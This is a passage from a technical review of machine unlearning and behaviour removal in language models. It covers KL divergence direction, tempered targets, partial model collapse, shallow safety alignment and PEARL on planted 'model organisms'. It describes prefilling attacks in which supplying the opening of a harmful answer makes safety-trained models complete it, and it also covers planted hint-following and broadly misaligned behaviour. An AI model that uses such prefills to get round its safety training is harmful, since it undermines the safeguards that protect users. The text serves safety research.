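where f is the classifier's output and T is a temperature of at least 1. With T at 2.5, the probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 become 0.9996 and 0.063 before reweighting, and the memorised answer's final share falls from 91% to 14%. In the bound on Forget Error, M^(1/T) replaces M, so 399 becomes about 11. In exchange, the error shrinks more slowly as the classifier improves, and the bound gains a bias term that remains even with a perfect classifier.

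Tempering also flattens the distributions the model should keep. At the same temperature, the probability of a retained fact with a single alternative falls from 0.95 to 0.76. In simulations with Gaussian data, Retain Error rose with temperature in every setting. Forget Error fell steadily as temperature increased for the most concentrated forget distribution, but for the widest one it was lowest without tempering.

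Block and colleagues then removed 5% or 10% of the TOFU authors from Llama 3.1 8B. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a high value means the test detected no clear difference between them. With T at 2.5, the classifier method's forget quality was 0.91 for the smaller forget set and 0.67 for the larger one. Without tempering, it was 0.000 for both. The best fine-tuning methods reached 0.79 on the smaller set (negative preference optimisation) and 0.54 on the larger (SimNPO, a simplified version of it).

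For the smaller forget set, the length-adjusted probability of correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.42. The answers hardly changed, because the test always takes the most likely token and tempering does not alter the ranking of tokens. A user who samples answers at random would probably see more errors. Block and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest forget quality, which can only be measured with a retrained model. Forget quality compares a fixed set of answers, and Cho and colleagues found that this kind of score can miss leaked text.

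### How hard each direction pushes

Reverse KL has looked like the better choice so far, because it gives more weight to leftovers. But training follows the gradient of a loss, and a large loss can have a small gradient. A language model computes a logit z_j for each token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k). Write [k = j] for a quantity that is 1 when k and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Then

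∂ log p_k / ∂z_j = [k = j] − p_j

In forward KL only the term −Σ q_k log p_k depends on the model, so its gradient is

∂KL(q, p) / ∂z_j = −Σ q_k ([k = j] − p_j) = p_j − q_j

For reverse KL, the model's probabilities also appear as the weights in the average:

∂KL(p, q) / ∂z_j = Σ p_k ([k = j] − p_j) (log(p_k/q_k) + 1)

= p_j (log(p_j/q_j) − KL(p, q))

The +1 terms cancel because the probabilities sum to one.

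The forward gradient is the difference between the model's probability and the target's. The reverse gradient depends on how far a token's log ratio, log(p_j/q_j), is from the average log ratio, which is the KL. When one token has nearly all the probability, the average is close to that token's log ratio, so its gradient is close to zero. For a model at (0.999, 0.001) and a target of (0.5, 0.5), the gradient on the top logit is about 0.50 for forward KL and 0.007 for reverse KL.

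The table applies these formulas to a model that should refuse a question 99 times in 100. Each gradient is with respect to the logit of answering.

| Probability that the model answers | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL pushes harder than forward KL against an occasional behaviour, while forward KL pushes harder against a near-certain one. This suggests that reverse KL works well for finishing a removal but not for starting one. A stricter target hardly helps it start. When the model shows the behaviour 99.9% of the time, changing the target from 50% refusals to 99% refusals raises the reverse KL gradient only from 0.007 to 0.011.

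*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) shows that the gradient of reverse KL has the same form as a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, with −log(p/q) as each token's reward. The update weights each token by how often the model would produce it, so the model learns little from alternatives it almost never produces. Reinforcement learning methods that compare groups of sampled responses have a related problem, since they get no signal when every response in a group scores the same. Some unlearning methods instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

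### Tests on masked diffusion models

The most direct test of this prediction comes from masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked tokens and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) hide the question from the original model and use its predictions as the training target. They train the model to respond to a question it should forget as if it had not seen the question. A setting τ adjusts the target from equal probability for every token at τ = 0 to the original model's prediction without the question at τ = 1.

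The target clearly affected what replaced the forgotten facts. When asked for a fictional author's date of birth, the model trained with τ at 1 gave a fluent but wrong date, while the model trained with τ at 0 produced broken text. Lee, Jeong and colleagues point out that both outputs count as forgetting on a benchmark that only checks for the right answer.

Their loss is KL(model, target), which is reverse KL, although they call it "forward". Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, point out the misnaming and compare the two directions. They prove that when a model gives one token probability 1 − ε, the reverse gradient is at most a constant times ε log(V/ε), where V is the vocabulary size, so it vanishes as the model becomes certain. The forward gradient does not vanish, and in a simplified calculation with a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens and a uniform target,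 forward KL gives the larger gradient once the model's confidence passes about 93%.

They then trained LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, to forget 10% of TOFU, changing only the direction of the divergence. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct token a probability above 0.9 at 92% of the positions tested. After nine epochs (passes through the forget set), this share had fallen to 35.5% with reverse KL and 8.5% with forward KL. Both shares had levelled off by then.

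The flattening matters because both directions of the divergence have the same minimum, where the model equals the target. A weak gradient explains slow progress, but it doesn't fully explain why the runs settled at different levels. Garber and Tirer suggest that the network's non-convex loss surface causes the difference. On tokens that complete a stored fact, the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the question fell by only about 20%, although Lee, Jeong and colleagues had reported that their training settled near its target.

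Garber and Tirer also found a fault in the target. The original method hides the question but masks only a random part of the answer, so the target model's input may still include an author's name, such as "Hsiao Yun-Hwa", when it predicts the rest of the sentence. The target then contains some of the information that unlearning should remove. They fixed this by masking the whole answer when computing the target. The table shows the effect of each change on LLaDA-8B. The second column is the average probability per token of the answers to be forgotten, and the third is the overlap between the model's answers to retained questions and the correct answers, where 1 is complete overlap.

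| Training | Probability of forgotten answers | Overlap on retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.337 | 0.808 |
| Reverse KL, partly masked target | 0.153 | 0.467 |
| Forward KL, partly masked target | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| Reverse KL, fully masked target | 0.016 | 0.409 |
| Forward KL, fully masked target | 0.008 | 0.802 |

In both models tested, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, fixing the target lowered the probability of the forgotten answers more than changing the direction of the divergence did, although Garber and Tirer present the direction as the main factor. On LLaDA-8B, only the two changes together preserved the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

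Garber and Tirer also tried supervised fine-tuning on empty answers, which minimises forward KL to a different target. The answers to be forgotten kept a probability of 0.245, and the overlap on retained questions fell to 0.513, so the right KL direction worked badly with a poor target. Most of the comparisons come from single training runs, and when Garber and Tirer reran the original method, they could not match its published results.

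### When the direction hardly matters

Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *LEAF-OPD* that the direction of KL made little difference when the target was good. They worked with ordinary left-to-right models and took the target from a "teacher", a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to refuse. The student writes a response without that instruction, and training moves its prediction at every token towards the teacher's.

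A teacher that refuses correctly when it generates the whole answer itself can still be a poor target. If the student has already written "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", a weak teacher that would have refused at the first token tends to complete the sentence with the correct city. The target then still contains the fact the student is meant to forget. Pang and colleagues fixed this with a short round of supervised fine-tuning that taught the teacher to oppose the factual answer throughout the response.

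Pang and colleagues measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the forgotten ones after unlearning 1% of TOFU. With the strong teacher, the overlap was about 0.003 for both directions of KL, on both Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B. With the weak teacher, reverse KL left an overlap of 0.74 on Llama2-7B and 0.55 on Qwen3-8B, while forward KL left 0.04 and 0.003. They attribute this gap to the gradients, which under forward KL let the student learn more from the few positions where a weak teacher gives a useful signal.

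Refusal is also a different target from the retrained reference model. A Llama2-7B model trained without the forgotten authors still had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers, because its guesses share many words with them. An overlap of 0.003 is excellent if the goal is refusal, but it is far below the retrained model's. Forget quality was only 0.014, low enough for the statistical test to distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one.

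### The divergence can change the target

In these experiments the target was fixed and only the measure of distance varied. A developer can instead ask for the distribution closest to the original model that is at least a given distance from the unwanted data. In this case the choice of divergence determines the target. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, derive the solution for image generators in three cases. Let u be the distribution to be forgotten. The solutions are

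Reverse KL: p(y) ∝ p0(y)^a / u(y)^b

Forward KL: p(y) ∝ p0(y) − λu(y)

Likelihood limit: p(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(−λu(y))

The first two versions use the same direction of KL to measure both closeness to the original and distance from the unwanted distribution. The likelihood version uses reverse KL to keep the model close to the original and limits how likely the model's outputs are, on average, under u. The constants a, b and λ depend on how much separation the developer requires.

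Under the mixture model, the forward KL solution is exactly the retain distribution p_r when u is p_f and λ equals γ, because p0 − γp_f = (1 − γ)p_r. The developer still has to choose the right λ.

The difference matters most for wanted outputs that slightly resemble the unwanted ones. In the invented example below, output C is unwanted and output A resembles it a little. The constants are set so that each method leaves C at about 1.1%.

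| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model p0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Unwanted distribution u | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| After reverse KL | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| After forward KL | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| After a likelihood limit | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL divides by u, so it changes the balance between A and B even though u is small for both. Khalafi and colleagues show the same effect with a mixture of three Gaussians. Removing one with reverse KL pushes the other two away from it, while the likelihood limit leaves them almost in place. They also removed horses from pictures of cowboys made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. At the same level of removal, the likelihood limit kept the pictures closer to the original model's than did an existing method whose target is similar to the reverse KL target.

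Khalafi and colleagues' proofs for the two KL versions rely on continuous outputs, so they don't carry over directly to text. The researchers also warn that a real network may be unable to represent the target. They expect a large gap when the wanted and unwanted concepts are closely entangled or when the developer demands very strong removal.

### Training on the model's own answers

A developer may not be able to write down a target at all, but may still be able to say which of two answers is better. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, use this idea in a method called partial model collapse. Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a generative model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. The method tries to cause it only for the forget questions:

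1. Sample n responses to a forget question from the current model.
2. Score each response with a reward function r and pick one of them with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is now a temperature for the selection.
3. Fine-tune the model on the chosen response and on the retain set.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

The correct answer enters the training data only if the model produces it. In the experiments, responses that overlapped less with the model's original answer received higher rewards.

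Scholten and colleagues prove that the process converges. If the original model gives nonzero probability to responses with the highest possible reward, r*, then for every forget question the average of exp(r) tends to exp(r*) and its variance tends to zero. The theorem assumes no statistical error (unlimited samples) and no function approximation error (a model that can represent any distribution).

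The link to reinforcement learning is easiest to see when n is large. One round then multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/τ) and normalises, so after t rounds the distribution on forget questions is

p_t(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(t × r(y)/τ)

This is the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β = τ/t. The penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks with every round, because each round starts from the latest model. Repeated rounds can therefore make a bad response as rare as the developer likes, even if it would survive any single round. For example, say τ is 1, the old answer has a reward of 0 and a starting probability of 99.9%, and the only alternative has a reward of 1. The two answers are about equally likely after seven rounds, and after fourteen the old answer's probability is below one in a thousand.

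With few samples this can fail. If the model gives the old answer 99.9% of the time and the developer draws five responses, there is a 99.5% chance that all five will be the old answer, and the model then trains on the answer it should forget. Reverse KL has the same difficulty with near-certain behaviour. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gives the same answer could not improve, but say they did not see this problem in practice.

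They tested the method on 10% of TOFU with three models of up to 12 billion parameters. It gave a better trade-off between forgetting and general usefulness than gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and fine-tuning on "I don't know". The unlearned models mostly invented facts, produced gibberish or said that no information was available. The reward penalised only similarity to the old answer, so all three outcomes satisfied it.

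Negative preference optimisation often made the correct answer to a multiple-choice question the least likely option, so an attacker could find the forgotten fact by choosing that option. Partial model collapse showed no such pattern. Scholten and colleagues left relearning tests to future work, so their results show suppression but can't establish robust removal.

### What the retain data do not support

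Scholten and colleagues also analyse a simpler process with no reward, in which a model of several categories trains repeatedly on a mix of retained examples and its own samples. They prove that the model's probability for any category absent from the retained examples tends to zero. Dilution alone explains this. If half of each round's data comes from the retain set and half from the model, an absent category's expected probability halves every round, falling to about a thousandth of its original value after ten rounds.

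Research on models that train on their own outputs also supports this view. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), a model that trained only on its own samples collapsed towards the centre of each cluster in the data, and mixing in real data prevented this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that training on such a mix converges to the best fit to the real data, provided the model starts close enough to that fit and the generated data do not have too much weight.

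If the retain set replaces the real data, these results imply that repeated training on retained examples and the model's own outputs removes whatever the retain set does not support, including behaviour the developer wants to keep. This is an inference that none of the three papers tests on a language model. For example, a bilingual model with an English-only retain set could lose its second language along with the behaviour the developer meant to remove. The loss would probably be slower if the model's own samples came from prompts in that language, because the English examples would affect its answers to those prompts only through shared weights.

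Scholten and colleagues found that scores on general knowledge and science benchmarks fell only a little after partial model collapse. But their models generated responses only to the forget questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to other skills if a model also trained on its own answers to ordinary prompts.

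## Third view: matching holds only in the contexts used for training

On the third view, a fine-tuned model matches its target only in the contexts that training covers, and the old behaviour can survive in the rest. A target and a divergence determine how the model should respond in a given context, but training applies them in only some contexts. For instance, a developer who wants to remove a backdoor often doesn't know its trigger and may never include it in a training prompt.

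Let c stand for a context, which is a prompt plus whatever part of the response the model has written so far, and let w(c) be its share of the contexts used in training. With forward KL, training minimises the average

L(p) = Σ w(c) KL(q(·|c), p(·|c))

over all contexts. A context with w(c) = 0 adds nothing to this sum. Imagine one model that has lost a bad behaviour everywhere and another that differs from it only in contexts of zero weight, where it still misbehaves. Both have the same loss, so keeping the behaviour in those contexts costs nothing.

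A backdoor with a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the average loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% on triggered prompts. Its loss there is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one training prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, this adds 0.0046 to the average loss. Raising the probability of the right answer on ordinary prompts from 99.0% to about 99.5% would lower the average by the same amount. A developer who watches only the average could therefore easily miss the backdoor.

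If triggered prompts have any positive weight in the loss, however small, the loss reaches its minimum only when the model also matches the target on them. A flexible enough model should therefore lose the behaviour eventually, though slowly. But the loss doesn't depend on the model's behaviour on triggered prompts when their weight is zero, and more training doesn't change that.

### Prompts and partial responses

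A training set can cover a prompt without covering all the ways a response to it might begin. Write s for a partial response, including the empty one. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses splits into a sum over partial responses:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(s|x) KL(q(·|x, s), p(·|x, s))

Each partial response is weighted by the probability that the target generates it. SFT on refusals therefore covers the openings of refusals but gives no weight to those of harmful answers. For reverse KL, the same formula holds with p and q exchanged, so each opening is weighted by the probability that the model itself generates it. On-policy training covers harmful openings at first, but their weight shrinks as the model stops producing them.

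Suppose a trained model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, but completes 95% of the harmful answers it starts. In ordinary use, it gives a harmful answer about once in 10,500 attempts. If someone supplies the opening, it completes the harmful answer 95% of the time. Pang and colleagues' weak teacher had a similar problem with half-written answers.

### Forgetting as a change in the inferred task

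Kotha and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of why a skill can vanish in one context and survive in another. They proposed that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning can change this inference while leaving the skill in place. In their experiments, a different prompt could restore a lost skill, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026).

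Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the model performs the old task are its prior odds multiplied by how many times as likely the prompt is under that task as under the new one. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the odds on an ordinary prompt from 9 to 1 in favour of the old task to 99 to 1 against. Adding a cue that is 1,000 times as likely under the old task would bring them back to about 10 to 1 in favour. The old behaviour would then appear about 91% of the time with the cue, compared with 1% without it. The results in *Conditional misalignment* fit this pattern, but applying task inference to them is an extrapolation from Kotha and colleagues' work.

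*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) models task inference with two linear experts, one for an old task A and one for a new task B, and a gate that sends a share ε of the task B inputs through expert A. If the output is the gated sum of the two experts, expert A gets a share ε of the learning signal from task B (1% when ε is 0.01, 20% when ε is 0.2) and expert B gets the rest. Earlier training on task A raises ε, so later fine-tuning on task B does more damage to expert A. A skill can therefore disappear because the gate no longer selects its expert or because the expert itself has changed, and a new prompt can undo only the change in the gate.

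Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether the knowledge survives. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half was nearly 100% when they retrained the model as it was after 150 steps, and 96% when they retrained it as it was at the end of fine-tuning. The retraining data didn't include the tested facts, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call what it lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a given task.

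### Safety training that changes the first few tokens

The best-known evidence about partial responses comes from models trained to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful answers. The KL divergence between each model's two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

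Changing the opening of a response is enough to make a model refuse because base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained Llama model almost never answered harmful requests on its own, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

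Qi and colleagues attribute this to what the training covers. People who write example responses for SFT don't write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives hardly any penalty for what would come next. As an extreme case, they describe a model that assigns probability 0 to the first token of a harmful answer and probability 1 to the rest of the answer given that token. The whole answer then has probability 0, but the model would still complete it if given the first token.

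They then fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training example began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before turning into a refusal. Harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was given 40. An automated search for prompts that defeat safety training also succeeded less often (18.4%, down from 36.5%), though the new examples didn't target it. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

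Later work adds a second cause, which applies even where the weight is high. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to continue in the direction a response has already taken. In SFT, this tendency affects the forward KL gradient, p − q, where q is 1 for the correct token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a refusal, the gradient is −0.99, but if it gives a later word 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that when the next token has a probability above 1 − ε, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits has a squared size below 2ε.

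Training thus gives full weight to late refusal tokens, where little is left to learn, and no weight to contexts in the middle of a harmful answer. The proof assumes that the base model is nearly certain of later tokens. Measurements by Lyu and colleagues support only a weaker version of this assumption, and the group counts probabilities around 0.5 as high for ordinary text. At 0.5 the gradient is still −0.5, so near-certainty can't be the whole explanation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow safety training to a weaker signal at later positions.

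Training need not be shallow. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation before it commits to a decision, and the trained and untrained versions diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a flawed chain of reasoning during reinforcement learning and rewarded them for recovering. The supplied reasoning was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, safety scores rose by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, even though the disguised requests in the tests came without any supplied reasoning.

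### Two organisms with different coverage

He and colleagues applied the same idea to removing a planted behaviour. Their two model organisms differ in what a developer can cover.

The narrow-trigger organism is the hint-following model. Its hints come with multiple-choice questions and take several forms, such as a supposed expert's opinion or a piece of grading code. A developer who knows about the hints can put them in the training prompts. He and colleagues built a suppression set of 1,000 hinted questions with sound reasoning and correct answers. The broad-trigger organism is the broadly harmful model, which they fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It has no known trigger, so its suppression set is 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

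He and colleagues compared their own method, PEARL, with SFT, gradient ascent, an SFT variant called Prefix-SFT and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Prefix-SFT starts from part of a bad response, adds a fixed sentence of correction and trains the model on that sentence and a good answer. They matched the number of prompts and gradient updates across methods, but SFT ran at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and GRPO and PEARL at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and PEARL sampled up to three times as many responses as GRPO.

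### The state-distribution argument and PEARL

In an appendix, He and colleagues argue that once ordinary on-policy training has partly suppressed a behaviour, the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start, because nearly all responses that start from the prompt alone are good. If a model follows the hint in 2% of its responses and GRPO samples four per question, about 92% of the groups contain no hint-following. Retraining on bad data then takes the model into states that the suppression training rarely visited.

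The argument comes from imitation learning, which trains a system by demonstration. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that a learner should train on the states it reaches through its own mistakes, as well as on an expert's demonstrations. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides related evidence. Base models of seven billion parameters learned a harmful exploit under reinforcement learning, while safety-trained models of the same size learned little or none of it because they rarely produced harmful responses for the training to reinforce.

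PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning) adds the missing starting points to GRPO:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training prompt from the misbehaving model, and store those that show the bad behaviour.
2. Optionally, run one epoch of SFT on good responses, so that the model produces at least some of them.
3. Set up three contexts for each prompt: the prompt alone, and two that add the beginning of a stored bad response, cut at a random point. The cut falls within the first 256 tokens for the narrow-trigger organism and the first 40 for the broad-trigger one.
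4. Let the current model continue several times from each context.
5. Score only the continuation. For hinted questions, the right answer earns +1 and the hinted one −1, and PEARL drops responses with any other answer. For the broad-trigger organism, another model (GPT-4o-mini) rates how well the continuation fits human values, on a scale converted to run from −1 to +1.
6. Turn each score r into (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that context, and skip contexts where the scores hardly vary.
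7. Update the model on the continuations alone, so that it never learns to write the bad openings.

In terms of the weighted objective, about two-thirds of PEARL's starting points are partial bad responses. Comparing scores within each context matters because the prompt alone, the easiest starting point, could otherwise dominate training.

### Results on the narrow-trigger organism

The exploit rate is the share of questions where a model answers correctly without a hint but switches to the wrong answer when a hint suggests it. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B on 200 new questions, with means and standard deviations over three runs for the treated models.

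| GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% |
| Organism | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| SFT | 57.2 ± 1.7% | 51.1 ± 1.9% | 5.9 ± 0.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 ± 2.1% | 31.8 ± 3.9% | 44.7 ± 4.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 56.8 ± 1.8% | 48.5 ± 2.0% | 8.4 ± 2.2% |
| GRPO | 56.1 ± 1.6% | 50.8 ± 2.4% | 6.6 ± 2.2% |
| GRPO after SFT | 56.0 ± 1.4% | 48.6 ± 2.1% | 7.2 ± 1.5% |
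| PEARL | 58.7 ± 1.6% | 55.4 ± 1.9% | 2.0 ± 0.7% |

All the methods except gradient ascent brought the exploit rate far below the original model's 26.1%. By the first view's standard, they removed too much. The training data rewarded ignoring hints altogether, and the models moved towards doing so.

He and colleagues then retrained the treated models on the bad data. After 2,000 examples, the exploit rate was 35.5 ± 1.1% for SFT, 35.4 ± 3.9% for Prefix-SFT, 36.3 ± 2.8% for GRPO and 21.8 ± 1.8% for PEARL. PEARL was the most durable, but its rate still rose about tenfold.

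In the milder test, on 6,000 maths and coding problems, the exploit rate rose to 11.1 ± 2.2% for SFT, 12.4 ± 2.6% for GRPO and 4.1 ± 0.9% for PEARL. The rate roughly doubled for all three, so PEARL's advantage on this test comes mostly from its lower starting rate.

The smaller Qwen3-4B gave a less tidy picture:

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
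| Original model | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Organism | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| SFT | 47.4 ± 1.6% | 45.6 ± 1.7% | 3.9 ± 0.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.5 ± 2.8% | 0.7 ± 0.6% | 0.6 ± 0.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 47.0 ± 1.8% | 44.8 ± 2.0% | 4.7 ± 1.0% |
| GRPO | 25.1 ± 7.4% | 1.3 ± 1.1% | 74.8 ± 9.5% |
| GRPO after SFT | 40.8 ± 2.6% | 41.6 ± 2.3% | 1.3 ± 0.5% |
| PEARL | 49.7 ± 1.7% | 48.1 ± 1.8% | 1.6 ± 0.6% |

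Gradient ascent has the lowest exploit rate in this table only because it damaged the model so badly that the model got almost every hinted question wrong. GRPO alone failed completely. He et al. attribute this to a lack of variety in the sampled responses, which left the method with nothing to compare. Running one epoch of SFT first fixed the problem.

SFT was the most durable method on Qwen3-4B after enough retraining. After 500 bad examples, SFT and PEARL both had an exploit rate of about 7.5%, but after 2,000, SFT's rate was much lower. He and colleagues credit the suppression data, which targeted the hints directly. That fits the third view, because SFT covered the triggered prompts. But the targeting can't be the full explanation, since SFT used equally targeted data on GPT-OSS-20B and did much worse than PEARL there.

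### Results on the broad-trigger organism

For the organism without a trigger, He and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each and counted a reply as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 30 out of 100. The organism's misalignment rate was 29.5%. The table shows the rates after suppression and after further training on insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both began with an epoch of SFT.

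| GPT-OSS-20B | After suppression | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never suppressed | 1.45 ± 0.23% | 13.31 ± 1.48% | 26.52 ± 2.50% |
| SFT | 3.83 ± 0.84% | 7.21 ± 1.21% | 14.82 ± 2.44% |
| Gradient ascent on the insecure code | 4.28 ± 1.13% | 9.41 ± 1.63% | 14.09 ± 3.02% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56 ± 0.78% | 5.12 ± 1.48% | 12.54 ± 3.31% |
| GRPO | 3.15 ± 1.87% | 4.30 ± 1.90% | 6.28 ± 1.92% |
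| PEARL | 1.02 ± 0.72% | 1.15 ± 0.54% | 1.67 ± 0.70% |

On 48 further questions not used in its training, PEARL also had a lower rate than SFT after retraining on 18,000 examples, at 2.0 ± 0.6% against 10.4 ± 2.2%. GPT-4o-mini supplied both PEARL's reward and these scores, so PEARL might only have learned to produce replies that GPT-4o-mini scores well. With three other models as judges, however, the rates after 18,000 examples were 0.5% or less for PEARL and 13% or more for SFT. Training on the reasoning problems didn't bring this behaviour back for any of the main methods.

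The original model, in the first row of the table, picked up the behaviour faster than all five treated models, so even SFT passes the usual relearning test for robust removal. But the treated models had also had extra safety training, which may slow any later training towards harmful replies. A fairer control would give the original model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code.

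PEARL's lead over GRPO shrinks in a fairer comparison. When He and colleagues left out the SFT stage and let both methods sample 24 responses per prompt, the share of misaligned replies went from 0.50% to 1.50% with GRPO after 18,000 examples, and from 0.13% to 0.12% with PEARL. Each test had 800 replies, so the final counts were about twelve misaligned replies for GRPO and one for PEARL. He and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs.

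### Is coverage what makes removal last?

Prefix-SFT is the best check on the state-distribution argument, because it uses the same stored bad responses as PEARL and cuts them by the same rule. Under retraining, it did no better than plain SFT on the narrow-trigger organism and only slightly better on the broad-trigger one. This suggests that covering those states isn't enough to match PEARL's durability, and that training on the model's own continuations matters too. Prefix-SFT may also have done worse because its correction was a fixed sentence, which the model could learn to produce after a bad opening without learning much else.

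The broad-trigger result raises another problem for the argument. PEARL trained the model to recover from harmful replies to general questions, but the retraining data consisted of coding tasks, so retraining didn't pass through the states that PEARL had covered. On the narrow-trigger organism the overlap was close, since both used hinted questions and responses that follow the hint, yet PEARL withstood retraining less well there. The two tests aren't equally hard, because the narrow-trigger data teach the unwanted behaviour directly, while the insecure code teaches it only as a side effect. Even so, direct overlap can't explain PEARL's best result. Something the model learned about conversations from PEARL must have limited what it later learned from code.

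He and colleagues also acknowledge that PEARL can cover only the kinds of failure that one organism shows, because all the stored responses come from that organism.

### Networks generalise

Fine-tuning can change behavior even in contexts that have zero weight in training, which is the main objection to the third view. Training the broad-trigger organism on code changed its answers to everyday questions that were never in the data. In the milder test, training on reasoning problems without planted hints doubled the exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the failed GRPO model's exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2%, probably by restoring the model's ability to answer questions at all.

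Palit and colleagues worked out one way in which this happens. In their simplified model of memory, each fact has a key, a vector that represents what the question is about:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is a part that all keys share, e_i is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. When the model trains only on new facts, the internal state of an old fact moves at a rate of about

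−α × (average error gradient of the new facts)

The old fact has zero weight in training, but it still moves whenever α is above zero and the new facts push in a common direction. They do so when their answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. If the answers are spread across all of it, the pushes largely cancel.

Palit and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Fine-tuning on new facts made its recall of old facts left out of the fine-tuning data collapse, then partly recover, then slowly decline. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, old facts also collapsed. They recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products, whose type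 gives a clue to the manufacturer. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model and describe their simplified model as deliberately extreme.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible finding, that fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if the training also includes pretraining data, which the model can generate itself. If the model's behavior stayed the same in contexts given zero weight during fine-tuning, giving them weight again would make no difference. Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters.

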